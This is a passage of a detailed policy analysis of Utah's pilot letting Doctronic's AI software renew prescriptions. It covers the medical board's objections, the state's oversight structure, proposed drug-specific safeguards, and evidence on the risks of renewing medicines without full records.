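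The physician's approval was a real safeguard for patients using the service that April, but it was limited because the reviewing doctor worked for Doctronic and relied largely on what the software had collected. According to the Utah Medical Board minutes, Smith warned at the May meeting that AI is only as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out part of their medical history, deliberately or not. A doctor who reads the same incomplete history may miss the same problem.

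Once the pilot leaves Phase One, doctors review cases only afterwards, if at all, so the approval does not answer the board's objection. Steinagel and Boyd promised that the software would first have to demonstrate consistent safety. Good data could persuade the board if its members think software may overlook things a clinician would catch, but no agreement rate would be high enough if they think only a licensed person should ever make the decision.

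The letter can be read either way, and the members may not all agree. In May, vice-chair Craig Davis described the information that would ease his concerns, so he at least seemed open to evidence. At a special meeting on AI in June, James Sutton, one of the physician assistants, complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this," according to the Utah Medical Board minutes.

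The board's argument also has a weak point that the state did not press. The signatories described what a clinician should do at each renewal but gave no evidence of how often clinicians do it. If many of them grant requests with little or no patient contact, as Doctronic claims, the software might ask patients more questions than a busy clinic does. But a patient's regular clinic may already have years of notes and test results, so a quick approval there may still be informed.

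### Who should have reviewed the pilot?

Steinagel and Boyd did not dispute that the board learned of the pilot only after it had started, but said that medical professionals had "rigorously reviewed" it before launch. By this account, the state had already met the board's demand for review by people with medical backgrounds, using reviewers from outside the board.

The officials did not name the reviewers or say whether the reviewers thought the pilot should go ahead. Their conclusion matters because a reviewer can suggest many improvements to a plan and still consider it unsafe. KUER asked the department about the reviewers' overall conclusions and got no immediate answer. The department told the station that state law did not require it to consult the board. That is a fair legal defense, but it doesn't explain why the office did not consult a panel of prescribers that advises its own department.

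The state has since moved toward the board's position on this point. In slides for the board, the state listed a new advisory group on health care AI that includes physicians, a pharmacist and a physician assistant, as well as researchers and policy experts. The AI office also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, so the state's choice of reviewers matters well beyond Doctronic.

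### Did financial motives prevail?

This was the board's most serious accusation and the one with the least support. The signatories did not say whose finances they meant and offered no evidence. Steinagel and Boyd replied for the state that neither Utah nor the Department of Commerce had an interest in any company's financial results or any aim beyond finding the best policy for the public.

The officials' denial of a financial interest applies only to the state. Doctronic will benefit if the pilot advances, and it employs the doctors who judge whether the software is ready. The officials also wrote that the state does not promote any private company, which is hard to reconcile with the tone of the department's launch announcement. An agency can favor a project without having a financial stake in it, and encouraging the use of AI is part of the AI office's job.

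A writer who studies economic and political history argued in a Deseret News opinion article (2026) that the accusation missed the point, because the cost and quality of care are not separate and more efficient medicine is better medicine. A patient who can renew a prescription at midnight instead of running out does receive better care. But the writer's argument depends on the cheaper renewal being as safe as the one it replaces, which the pilot is supposed to test.

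### Why the state would not pause

Steinagel and Boyd wrote that physician review meant the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was more cautious on its page about the pilot, where it reported no serious safety incidents after about three months but said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance. The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to the software and the doctor together, but the state would later have to trust the software alone.

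The officials also pointed to the office's "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. But the office could also end the agreement without a missed benchmark. The published contract includes no passing scores for the benchmarks, so the board could hardly predict when the office would use this power.

Finally, the officials offered to let board members review the pilot's data with the office, comment on future health care proposals, and recommend specialists to vet them. The data would include how often the software agreed with physicians and how often it escalated cases. The board was already due to receive the benchmark results under the contract, so only part of this offer was new. The officials did not offer the board any say in whether the pilot advanced.

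During a pause, Doctronic's doctors could presumably have kept renewing prescriptions through ordinary video visits, so most patients would have lost some convenience and the low price. The state would have stopped gathering data, which was its main reason for running the pilot. The Deseret News writer also made this argument and wanted the board to oversee the pilot rather than "kill" it before it produced evidence. The board had asked for a suspension, not a cancellation, but it set no end date or conditions, so the state could reasonably fear that a pause would last a long time.

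Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, doubted that the data would be worth the risk. He told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects the data, and that Utah could end up with both harmed patients and poor evidence. He wanted the state to suspend the program and redesign it. His case for a pause is stronger than the board's, because running a badly designed study longer would not fix its design.

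### The medical associations and Public Citizen

The board's outside supporters wanted different things. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the suspension. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed moving to later phases but did not ask for an end to Phase One. The American Medical Association (AMA) set out conditions for AI prescribing anywhere.

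The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Smith on June 25. It acknowledged that doctors were reviewing the renewals but objected to the plan to stop requiring their approval beforehand, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows them to be safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients.

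The ACP also warned against relying on agreement rates. Software can match doctors' decisions in nearly every case and still miss the few that could cause serious harm, so the ACP wanted evaluators to look for overlooked problems and for wrong approvals and denials. It noted that the reviewing physicians had rejected, or asked for more information about, some renewals the AI approved, and it took this as a reason to keep physicians involved. The ACP's position is a better reply to the state than the board's letter because the ACP accepts Phase One and addresses what comes next.

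In its May 13 letter to Boyd, Public Citizen (2026) went further and questioned Phase One itself. It feared that doctors under pressure to work quickly would become a "rubber-stamp" for the software, which researchers call automation bias. If that happened, the review would protect patients less than the state claimed, and the agreement rate would make the software look better than it was. The rejections the ACP mentioned show that Doctronic's doctors did not approve everything, but not how many mistakes they let through.

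Public Citizen also argued that the AI office should defer to the board on medical questions, and that continuing the pilot could normalize AI prescribing before there was good evidence for it. It overstated the board's request, describing it as a suspension pending review of the system's legality, safety and accountability, when the board had asked only for "further discussion."

On July 30, Public Citizen and ten other organizations took the campaign to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for boards like Utah's. Their *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asked the FSMB to press state boards to oppose AI renewals pending further review.

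The AMA had criticized the pilot from the start, and Perrone quoted its warning that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes." In June, AMA delegates adopted a policy on autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including AI that prescribes. Henry (2026) explained in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will lobby for laws requiring a treating physician to direct the use of such tools and developers to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Doctronic would struggle to meet the first condition even in Phase One, unless a company doctor who reviews a single renewal counts as the treating physician.

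### Doctronic and the Cicero Institute

Doctronic's founders argued in a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because patients go without medicine when they cannot get a timely renewal. They said 125,000 people die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed, and promised to "earn the right" to operate autonomously.

The comparison with current care is right, because a delayed renewal can also harm a patient. But the figure covers everyone who fails to take medicine properly, including many who forget doses, stop because of side effects or cannot afford the drug. A faster renewal would not help those people. The founders did not estimate how many deaths follow from expired prescriptions, so the figure is little help in estimating how many lives the service could save.

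An August opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). If this proved true of renewals, the ACP's demand for a physician's approval would make patients less safe. But the argument is about medicine in general, so Utah would still need evidence about this system.

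Adam Meier, director for health policy at the Cicero Institute, told Perrone that critics' resistance stems mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. The institute is a think tank that has written a template for state bills to license medical AI. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded it, so it has ties to an industry that would gain from looser rules.

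Meier's claim has some support. AMA delegates asked the association to study how licensing medical AI could affect the profession as well as patients, and AFT, a union with members in health care, signed the July letter. Doctors also have reason to pay attention to Oskowitz's prediction that AI will take over much more of their routine work. But renewals are an odd thing for them to protect, since even Doctronic presents them as an administrative burden on clinics. Economic self-interest also does little to explain the opposition of Public Citizen or of the National Health Law Program, which signed the July letter too. And doctors who fear for their income may still be right that a patient's kidneys need checking before a 90-tablet renewal.

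### The open-meetings objection and what followed

In a footnote to their reply, Steinagel and Boyd objected to how the board had produced its letter. They wrote that such recommendations "may only come out of public meetings" and that preparing one privately sidestepped the intent of Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act, which is meant to make public bodies deliberate and act openly. They still answered the letter's arguments and did not claim that it was void.

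The objection concerned a real duty but had no bearing on whether the pilot was safe. The board usually meets every two months, so after its March meeting it would have had to wait until May 21 or call a special meeting. At the May meeting, Robert Wing, an assistant attorney general, briefed the members on the Act and its exception for emergencies. Sutton then asked whether the board could vote on the letter, and the board ratified it unanimously. Both public members were there, so they apparently voted to ratify a letter they had chosen not to sign. The board had now approved the recommendation in public, but its earlier discussions had still been private.

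The debate then turned to how the state should handle such pilots in general. At the June meeting, Mark Staz of the FSMB said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover autonomous use. Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the board, pointed out in slides the state posted that the board had no defined way to review a pilot. He proposed a working group to examine what each AI system would be allowed to do and the evidence for it, and then advise the board. Grant Madsen, one of the two public members, thought the discussion had produced a good framework for moving forward.

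The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for July 16 included the working group, and the board scheduled an update on it for September 17. By early December, the board did not appear to have withdrawn its call for a suspension, and the state had not agreed to it. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that Utah had added three more AI pilots, including one for first-time acne prescriptions.

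## What power does the medical board have over the pilot?

The medical board cannot suspend the pilot, change its terms or keep it from moving to the next phase. It can only make recommendations, which is also most of what it does elsewhere. When the board helps DOPL judge a doctor, its recommendations matter because DOPL can act on the doctor's license. But Doctronic's software has no license, and DOPL has promised to take no action over renewals that follow the agreement.

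### What the board decides and what it recommends

The Utah Code's *Definitions*, the opening part of the state's licensing law, puts DOPL in charge of enforcement. DOPL investigates complaints, subpoenas witnesses and records, suspends or revokes licenses, orders people to stop unlawful practice and asks courts for injunctions. The Department of Commerce's executive director appoints DOPL's director with the governor's approval, and the governor can remove DOPL's director at any time.

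FindLaw's *Boards* (2025) lists the board's duties, which are mostly advisory. The board recommends rules, changes in the law, policies and budgets to DOPL's director. It also screens applicants, recommends whether to license them, and helps set standards for supervising people in training. The only listed matter it decides itself is the passing score for applicants' examinations. The list does not mention waivers for new technology. According to Counsel Stack's *Boards* (2026), the legislature last amended these duties in 2023. It created the AI office a year later.

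Under a separate statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Board* (2025), the medical board "shall regulate" osteopathic physicians, physician assistants and anesthesiologist assistants, but DOPL still has the power to investigate and punish them.

The board comes closest to making a binding decision in disciplinary hearings. When DOPL brings a formal case against a doctor, the board hears the evidence and determines the facts, unless DOPL's director arranges otherwise. It then issues a recommended order. If the director neither issues a final order nor starts further fact-finding within 20 days, the recommendation becomes final. The director can also change or reject it after consulting whoever issued it. Two-thirds of all the board's members can then ask the executive director of the Department of Commerce to review the director's order, and her decision is DOPL's final one.

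Eleven of the 14 board members signed the April letter, which would have been enough for a petition. But the petition procedure applies only to orders in formal cases, and the pilot operates under a contract. Any petition would also have gone to Busse, who heads the department that runs the pilot.

### Why its usual influence doesn't reach the pilot

The board can hear only the cases that DOPL brings. This normally limits the board very little, because DOPL has no reason to ignore a doctor who prescribes carelessly. For the pilot, however, DOPL agreed in advance not to bring the most obvious case, that the software is practicing medicine without a license.

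According to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), by the health law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the board considers itself best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care, meaning what a competent clinician would do in the same situation. State law partly supports this view, since it makes the board the usual finder of fact when a doctor's conduct is in question. Under the waiver, however, the AI office judges whether the software meets the standard of care.

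Persuading DOPL would not be enough to stop the pilot. The law directs the board's recommendations to DOPL's director, Steinagel, but only the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement early. Steinagel would still have to persuade Boyd, who runs the AI office, or Busse, who is above them both. The board sent its April letter to the AI office, which can end the pilot but has no legal duty to consult the board.

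### Two complaints about the same mistake

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical patient on lisinopril, reports swollen lips, which can signal a dangerous reaction, but still gets another 90 tablets. If she complains about the renewal, what happens next depends on who renewed the prescription.

| | Her own doctor | Doctronic's software |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the complaint | DOPL | The AI office, or Doctronic, which must report it to the office |
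| Who investigates | DOPL, sometimes with advice from a board member | The AI office, using reports from Doctronic |
| Who hears a formal case | Usually the medical board | No one, unless DOPL brings a case |
| Possible consequences | A warning letter, reprimand, probation, or loss of the license | A plan to fix the problem, new safeguards, or the end of the agreement |
| Who makes the final decision | DOPL's director, whose order the executive director can review | The AI office |

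The board could be involved in the doctor's case from the start. It can assign one of its members to help DOPL review complaints and advise the investigators, though that member may then have to sit out the hearing. If DOPL wanted to take emergency action against the doctor, it would first have to discuss the plan with at least three licensed members of the profession, chosen by the board's chair.

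In some ways the state has more power over Doctronic than over a doctor. It must prove a case before taking away a doctor's license, and the doctor can appeal. The AI office can end Doctronic's protection immediately and without giving a reason. But ending the protection would be a blunt response to one bad renewal, and the contract does not provide for fines.

Ruth could also complain to DOPL about the software. DOPL's promise in the contract posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement, so DOPL would need to know whether the company had broken it. It probably had, because the software should have passed the case to a physician. DOPL could then try to order Doctronic to stop, but the contract's procedure for breaches starts with the AI office asking the company for a plan, and it is unclear whether DOPL could act before the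 office had finished.

In Phase One, Ruth would have another option, because a Utah-licensed physician would also have approved the renewal. The waiver does not appear to protect doctors who review cases, so DOPL could investigate this physician and the board could hear the case as usual. In later phases, the only doctor involved before Ruth received the tablets might be the one named on the prescription, whom the waiver does protect. The board would therefore lose influence over individual renewals as the software became more independent.

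### Who oversees the pilot instead

The AI office runs the pilot day to day and receives Doctronic's reports. The contract gives DOPL no regular reports of its own.

Perrone said five AI specialists oversee the program but did not name them, and the contract does not mention such a panel. He may have meant the AI office's own staff. The office is about that size, since six of its people, including Boyd, attended the board's June meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board minutes.

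Perrone's account is compatible with the state's claim that medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, because doctors could have advised the office without having authority over its decision. But the state does not appear to have named those reviewers, so outsiders cannot check whether they had relevant experience or ties to the company.

The office is more open about its current advisers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists more than 20 people, at least 12 of whom have medical degrees. The others include a state legislator, a partner at the investment firm SpringTide Ventures, and Eric Fish, a partner at Hooper Lundy & Bookman. No one on the list sits on the medical board. The advisers review proposals, help set standards of evidence and suggest safeguards, but the office "makes every decision about whether a pilot goes forward." The page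 does not indicate whether any of them reviewed Doctronic before launch.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also advertised for more reviewers in its *Call for Reviewers* (2026). According to TechBuzz News, they are unpaid volunteers who do not need a Utah license. The office matches them to proposals by specialty and asks them to assess clinical safety and the likely benefit to public health. A proposal is usually 20 to 50 pages long, and reviewers have about a week to respond. That is enough time to notice an unsuitable drug or a missing safeguard, but probably not to test whether the software works as the company claims.

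Licensing boards may now see proposals earlier too. Under the privacy notice for applicants in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Contact Us*, the office may share companies' applications with licensing boards as well as with its clinical advisers, but it is not required to.

### Does the board really have no say?

Smith told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from news reports of its January launch. He complained that the state had given them no say, and this is true of the decisions that mattered most to the board, the launch and the refusal to suspend the program.

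Boyd's office has plainly responded to criticism of the kind the board had made. At the May meeting, he went through changes the office had made since the board raised its concerns, according to the Utah Medical Board minutes. His later slides, posted by the State of Utah, list several improvements to the pilot, including the outside check on Doctronic's data, the removal of a drug, and clarifications of who is liable under the service's terms and how the software should handle certain medicines. The slides do not credit the board with any particular change, and other critics were also pressing the office.

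The contract also promises the board benchmark results, but it sets no deadline for them and doesn't specify how much detail the board should get or who should provide it. The board did not sign the contract, so it probably could not enforce the promise. Doctronic's proposal described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn from the experience and "craft appropriate policies," which makes it harder to explain why nobody consulted the board before the launch.

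The state has kept it at least in part. Boyd told the board in slides that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another, and that most disagreements posed only mild risks. The slides included no percentages or case counts, so members could not have checked either claim from the slides alone. The May and June minutes do not mention anyone giving the board the full benchmark results, and it is unclear whether the board has received them since.

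Board members might be able to get more information through Utah's public records law. The contract states that the AI office's records may be open to the public, although the office treats a company's application as protected.

### Has the board's role changed?

The state now consults the board more but does not appear to have given it any new authority. The Utah Medical Licensing Board agenda for the special meeting in June listed two topics for discussion: how best to advise the AI office, and which experts the office should engage. Boyd also asked members to help assess how the existing pilots were performing.

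At that meeting, Smith asked whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group or peer review committee with the AI office. Steinagel explained the options, but the minutes do not list them. Under the statute, the board can recommend policy to DOPL's director, so it could surely make the proposal, but it could not compel the AI office to join the group or follow its advice.

Olsen also wrote in his slides, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, that Utah had no standard way to report near misses or harm from medical AI, and no clear distinction between a pilot and ordinary use. The working group he proposed would have given the board better information, but the board would still have had to persuade the AI office.

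The joint group that Boyd later described seems more directly connected to the office, which says it consults the group on new clinical proposals. By early December, the state did not appear to have given either the group or the board a vote on whether a pilot could start or advance.

The board may have its best formal chance to influence the policy if Utah tries to make AI renewals permanent. That would require changing the law, and the board can tell the relevant legislative committee whether it supports a change to a licensing act. Legislators do not need the board's approval, but they would have to consider public opposition from the state's own panel of medical practitioners.

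A permanent system could also restore some of the board's usual influence. In the slides, Boyd asked the members to help evaluate several long-term models. In one, a collaborating physician would oversee the AI, and DOPL could presumably discipline that physician if the arrangement failed. Another would resemble a doctor's path to a license, with an FDA evaluation, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by DOPL. If DOPL could suspend the software's license as it can a doctor's, the medical board might hear the evidence first.

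## How risky is it to renew a medicine without a full medical record or an examination?

The risk depends mainly on the medicine. A renewal based on an old label and the patient's own answers is unlikely to harm someone who takes an allergy tablet or vitamin D. With a blood thinner or a heart rhythm drug, a change the patient hasn't noticed can make the usual dose dangerous, and detecting that change may require a blood test or an ECG. Doctronic's original formulary included both low-risk and high-risk medicines.

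The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the board that wrongly interrupting a treatment can cause serious harm, as can wrongly continuing one. If the state requires more information before each renewal, Doctronic should catch more outdated prescriptions, but more patients will also wait for medicine they need.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

Doctronic can see through Surescripts which medicines a patient has collected, at what dose and on what dates. Long gaps between collections may suggest that the patient stopped taking a medicine. Patients could easily think the check covers more than this. Doctronic's web page *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* describes each renewal as "reviewed against your full medication history," but a medication history contains much less than a full medical history.

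In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed what a regular provider's electronic health record may add:

- laboratory results, such as creatinine, a measure of kidney function;
- blood pressure and heart rate over time;
- developments the patient may not mention, such as kidney disease, bipolar disorder or a pregnancy;
- allergies and bad reactions, including reactions to a single dose;
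- hospital discharge summaries and specialists' notes;
- the doctor's own concerns, for example that the patient isn't taking the medicine properly.

Hospital notes matter because a dispensing record shows when a patient received a drug but not when a doctor stopped it. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient on lisinopril, spends three days in hospital with a stomach infection. She becomes dehydrated, which harms her kidneys, and the doctors stop her lisinopril until her own doctor can retest them. Her old prescription may still look active in Surescripts. The software's questions cover recent medical events, so Ruth can report that the drug was stopped if she remembers it and understands why it matters, but she can't report a decline in kidney function that nobody has tested for.

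The software also can't examine her. A pharmacist could at least measure her blood pressure, as David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). A reading from a home monitor would partly make up for this, but the contract doesn't require one.

A health record would not solve every problem. According to the memorandum, about 96% of US acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified record systems by 2021, but those systems often fail to share information. A record from Ruth's doctor might not include her hospital stay. It would still show when she last had a blood test, which is useful to know even if the test was three years ago.

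### How the disputed medicines could do harm

The members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards who criticized the formulary were concerned about bleeding, abnormal heart rhythms, and the use of steroids and diuretics when records are incomplete.

**Apixaban and rivaroxaban** prevent blood clots, mostly in people who have an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation or who have had a clot before, but they also make bleeding harder to stop. The kidneys remove part of each drug, so failing kidneys can leave too much of it in the blood. For atrial fibrillation, the US label for apixaban recommends half the usual dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being at least 80 years old, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per deciliter. A man who has turned 80 and lost some kidney function since his last prescription could therefore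 be taking twice the recommended dose. The software would have his age and he could report his weight, but measuring his creatinine would require a blood test. He might also have started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. Surescripts would not show ibuprofen bought off the shelf, so he would have to report it himself.

**Clopidogrel** stops blood platelets from sticking together. Doctors often prescribe it for a limited period after placing a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. A patient who keeps renewing it past the planned stop date may risk bleeding for little benefit, and a dispensing record doesn't usually show that date. The heartburn drug omeprazole can also make clopidogrel less effective. Both drugs are on the formulary, and omeprazole is also available without a prescription.

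Flecainide corrects some abnormal heart rhythms but can cause fatal ones, especially in a damaged heart. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large American study begun in the 1980s, heart attack survivors who took flecainide or a similar drug died more often than those who took a placebo. So a patient who started flecainide safely may have to stop it after a heart attack or if heart failure develops. Most people would mention a heart attack, but early heart failure may feel like ordinary tiredness, and a doctor may need a heart scan to recognize it.

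Some patients take **prednisone**, a steroid, for a week or two, for example for an asthma attack, in doses that taper to nothing. If one of them uses a photo of the old bottle to request a renewal during the next attack, approving it would restart a treatment that was supposed to end, without anyone examining the patient. Others take prednisone for years, which can raise blood sugar, weaken bones and suppress the adrenal glands, which normally make a similar hormone. These patients can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly, so the software could harm them by either granting or refusing a renewal.

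**Chlorthalidone** lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys remove more salt and water. It can also lower potassium, which may disturb the heart's rhythm, and sodium, which can lead to confusion and falls. Mild shortages of either often cause no symptoms, so even a careful interview can miss them.

Psychiatric medicines raise a similar problem. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist who advises Drug Topics, doubted that AI could handle cases where a sudden event in a patient's life means the dose should change. The software would have to recognize the need and pass the case to a doctor. The AI office gave the example of a patient who takes an antidepressant and has since learned she has bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants can trigger mania, but the office proposed no special safeguards for these drugs.

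These examples show how harm could happen, but not how often. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Nolan (2026) reported that John Whyte of the American Medical Association argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Doctronic told her that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If it made one serious error per thousand renewals, 20,000 renewals would result in 20 serious errors. A small error rate among doctors would also add up, since they renew far more prescriptions, so the software's error rate is hard to judge without knowing theirs.

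### What the AI office proposed in May

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three policies on health records:

- **Option A, a firm requirement.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record.
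- **Option B, a recommendation.** Doctronic would have to offer the same two choices, but a patient could decline both, give a reason such as privacy, and still get a renewal.
- **Option C, no change.**

The office recommended Option B. It also proposed new rules for particular drugs, some of them much stricter than its policy on records, and changes to terms of service that limited the company's liability.

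| Medicine | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar rhythm drugs | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Before every refill, ask about signs of bleeding, including in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures; send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file before release |
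| Prednisone, methylprednisolone and other steroids | Never renew short tapering courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that, with attention to blood sugar, bones and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone | Require a basic blood chemistry test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure, sodium, potassium and related levels |

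These rules address the ways each drug can cause harm, but they leave out similar drugs. The office named clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug on the formulary that also causes bleeding. It named chlorthalidone but not hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide or torsemide, which can also disturb a patient's sodium and potassium levels. The office may have worked from the drugs critics mentioned rather than reviewing the whole list.

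### Which proposals took effect?

Flecainide, which the state has removed, was the only heart-rhythm drug in its class on the original list, so the office's wider proposal to remove the whole class affected no other medicine. Doctronic's public formulary still included flecainide on June 10, five weeks after the memorandum, though the company may have been slow to update the page. The formulary listed 190 medicines, which were the original 192 entries minus the butalbital combination and lidocaine patches.

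The other proposals are harder to trace. In his slides for the medical board, posted by the State of Utah, Boyd listed changes that suggest the office acted on both parts of the memorandum, but he gave no details. The state does not appear to have published an amended agreement with the new questions, blood tests and visit schedules, so patients and pharmacists cannot tell whether someone on apixaban now needs a recent kidney test before the software may recommend a renewal.

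The proposals may also conflict. Option B would let patients refuse to share their records, but a patient on apixaban would need current laboratory results on file. If she refused, she would have to supply the results another way or have new tests, so for her the recommendation to share records would be close to a requirement.

### Is the case for a softer rule convincing?

The office's main argument was that the formulary already excluded the medicines for which a health record matters most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office cites the signed contract as its source, but the contract has no such exclusion, and the formulary attached to it includes several drugs that need regular tests:

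- Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone. Doctors usually check a patient's thyroid levels about once a year after finding the right dose, because too much can cause bone loss and an irregular heartbeat.
- Furosemide removes excess fluid and can upset sodium, potassium and kidney function, so doctors test all three.
- Spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in someone who also takes lisinopril. Doctors check potassium and kidney function regularly.
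- Hydroxychloroquine treats lupus and rheumatoid arthritis but can permanently damage the retina. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly eye screening after five years of use, or sooner for patients at higher risk. This is not a laboratory test, but a dispensing record would not show it either.

All four were still on Doctronic's list in June. The memorandum itself also contains evidence against the claim. The office explains why records are useful by citing kidney tests for metformin and some blood pressure drugs, liver tests for statins, and thyroid tests. Metformin, several statins and levothyroxine are all on the formulary.

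The office may have meant only drugs whose helpful dose is very close to a harmful one. The formulary leaves out warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which need especially close monitoring. This is an important protection, but a patient's medical record still matters for the medicines that remain.

The office also cited the physician review in Phase One as a reason not to require records, but it did not propose a stricter records rule for the later phases.

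Access was the main argument against Option A. The office cited estimates that about 10% to 25% of US adults have no primary care provider, including one of 22% for Utah, and feared that a firm requirement would exclude the people the pilot could help most. These figures overstate how many people would be excluded, because a patient without a regular doctor could still qualify under Option A by accepting the free telehealth appointment. Option A would exclude only people who had no retrievable record, or would not share it, and who also declined the appointment. The office did not estimate how many people that would be. The appointment would cost Doctronic money and take some of the patient's time. It would not by itself measure kidney function, but a doctor could order a test.

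The office also hoped that Option B would produce useful data, including the reasons patients decline to share their records. Those reasons could help the state improve access to records, but they would not show how often a missing record led to a bad renewal. To find that out, Doctronic could have physicians review some cases without the patient's record and then with it, and count how often they changed their minds.

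### How do people renew prescriptions now?

The office argued that requiring a full record would hold Doctronic to a standard that other providers often do not meet. This is its best argument, since patients will often compare Doctronic with whatever else is available rather than with ideal care. But the memorandum contains little evidence on how safe those alternatives are.

Utah lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a medicine the patient is currently taking if it is on file at the pharmacy and is not a controlled substance. The pharmacist does not need the prescriber's permission and may dispense 30 days' supply or the amount last dispensed. Most other states have similar rules, usually for when the pharmacist has tried and failed to reach the prescriber. Some are called "Kevin's Law," after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with diabetes who died in 2014 after he could not refill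 an expired insulin prescription over the New Year holiday.

Under these laws, states already accept renewals based on limited information. But an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the patient can reach a prescriber, while Doctronic may grant several renewals in a row. A pharmacist can also see the patient and may have known them for years. Nau told Drug Topics that he hoped pharmacists would get at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI that has less information about the patient.

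The office describes clinics in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests or visits. Many doctors would recognize this, but the office acknowledges in its memorandum that national data on how carefully clinicians review each request are limited. It cites an article about medication errors when patients move between providers, which is a different problem. In many other clinics, nurses or pharmacists renew prescriptions under a written protocol that typically requires a visit within the past year and, for some drugs, a recent blood test, so they check information that Doctronic may lack.

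There is better evidence on one common error, dispensing a medicine after a doctor has stopped it. In a 2012 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Adrienne Allen and Thomas Sequist found that pharmacies dispensed about 1.5% of the medicines that doctors at a Massachusetts group practice had electronically discontinued. The researchers reviewed cases involving higher-risk drugs, such as blood thinners and blood pressure medicines, and found potential harm in 12% of them. These errors happened in ordinary care because news of the change did not reach the pharmacy, and Doctronic would face the same problem if it relied on dispensing data.

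Doctors at telehealth companies often renew medicines for patients they have never met and whose earlier records they cannot see. The office cites a 2016 study in which Lori Uscher-Pines and colleagues compared the telehealth company Teladoc with doctors' offices. They measured the quality of care for sore throats, bronchitis and back pain, so the study does not show that telehealth renewals of long-term medicines are safe.

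The office recognizes some of these limits in the memorandum. It notes that emergency doctors can examine a patient and that a local pharmacist may remember her. It also accepts that past records are most informative for long-term illness, because the right dose depends on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed. Neither a single dispensing record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures those changes, and the pilot is for patients with long-term illnesses. Yet a few pages later, the office compares Option B with renewals by pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics, and concludes that it is about as safe. The office may be right, but the memorandum does not provide enough evidence to establish this.

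Doctors could also reduce the number of renewals by renewing long-term medicines once a year, which they can do at an annual visit with the test results at hand. Doctronic's proposal, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, cites an American Medical Association article on how this can save physicians two hours a day. Yearly renewal would help Ruth, who has a doctor, but not someone who is temporarily without one.

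### How much harm comes from missed medicine?

Some patients who run out of medicine are in immediate danger. The label for apixaban warns that stopping it early raises the risk of clots, including those that cause strokes. A patient who stops clopidogrel soon after getting a stent may have a heart attack. Stopping metoprolol or atenolol suddenly can cause chest pain or a heart attack in people with heart disease. But a patient who misses a week of cholesterol tablets will probably come to no harm, and missing even a month of many of the vitamins on the formulary would rarely matter.

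The AI office relies on the same estimate as Doctronic's founders, 125,000 American deaths a year. It attributes the number to a 2014 article by Aurel Iuga and Maura McGuire, which reviews how missed medicine affects health care costs and didn't count deaths itself. The number is older than that article, and medical writers often trace it to a 1998 article in the trade magazine *Business & Health*, published more than a decade before apixaban and rivaroxaban reached US pharmacies.

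Such estimates are difficult to make because people who take their medicine reliably also tend to look after themselves in other ways. In several drug trials, patients who took their placebo faithfully died less often than patients who did not, although the placebo could not have saved them. A simple comparison of death rates would therefore overstate how many lives the medicine saved. The true number could still be large, but 125,000 is too uncertain to use in calculating the pilot's benefits.

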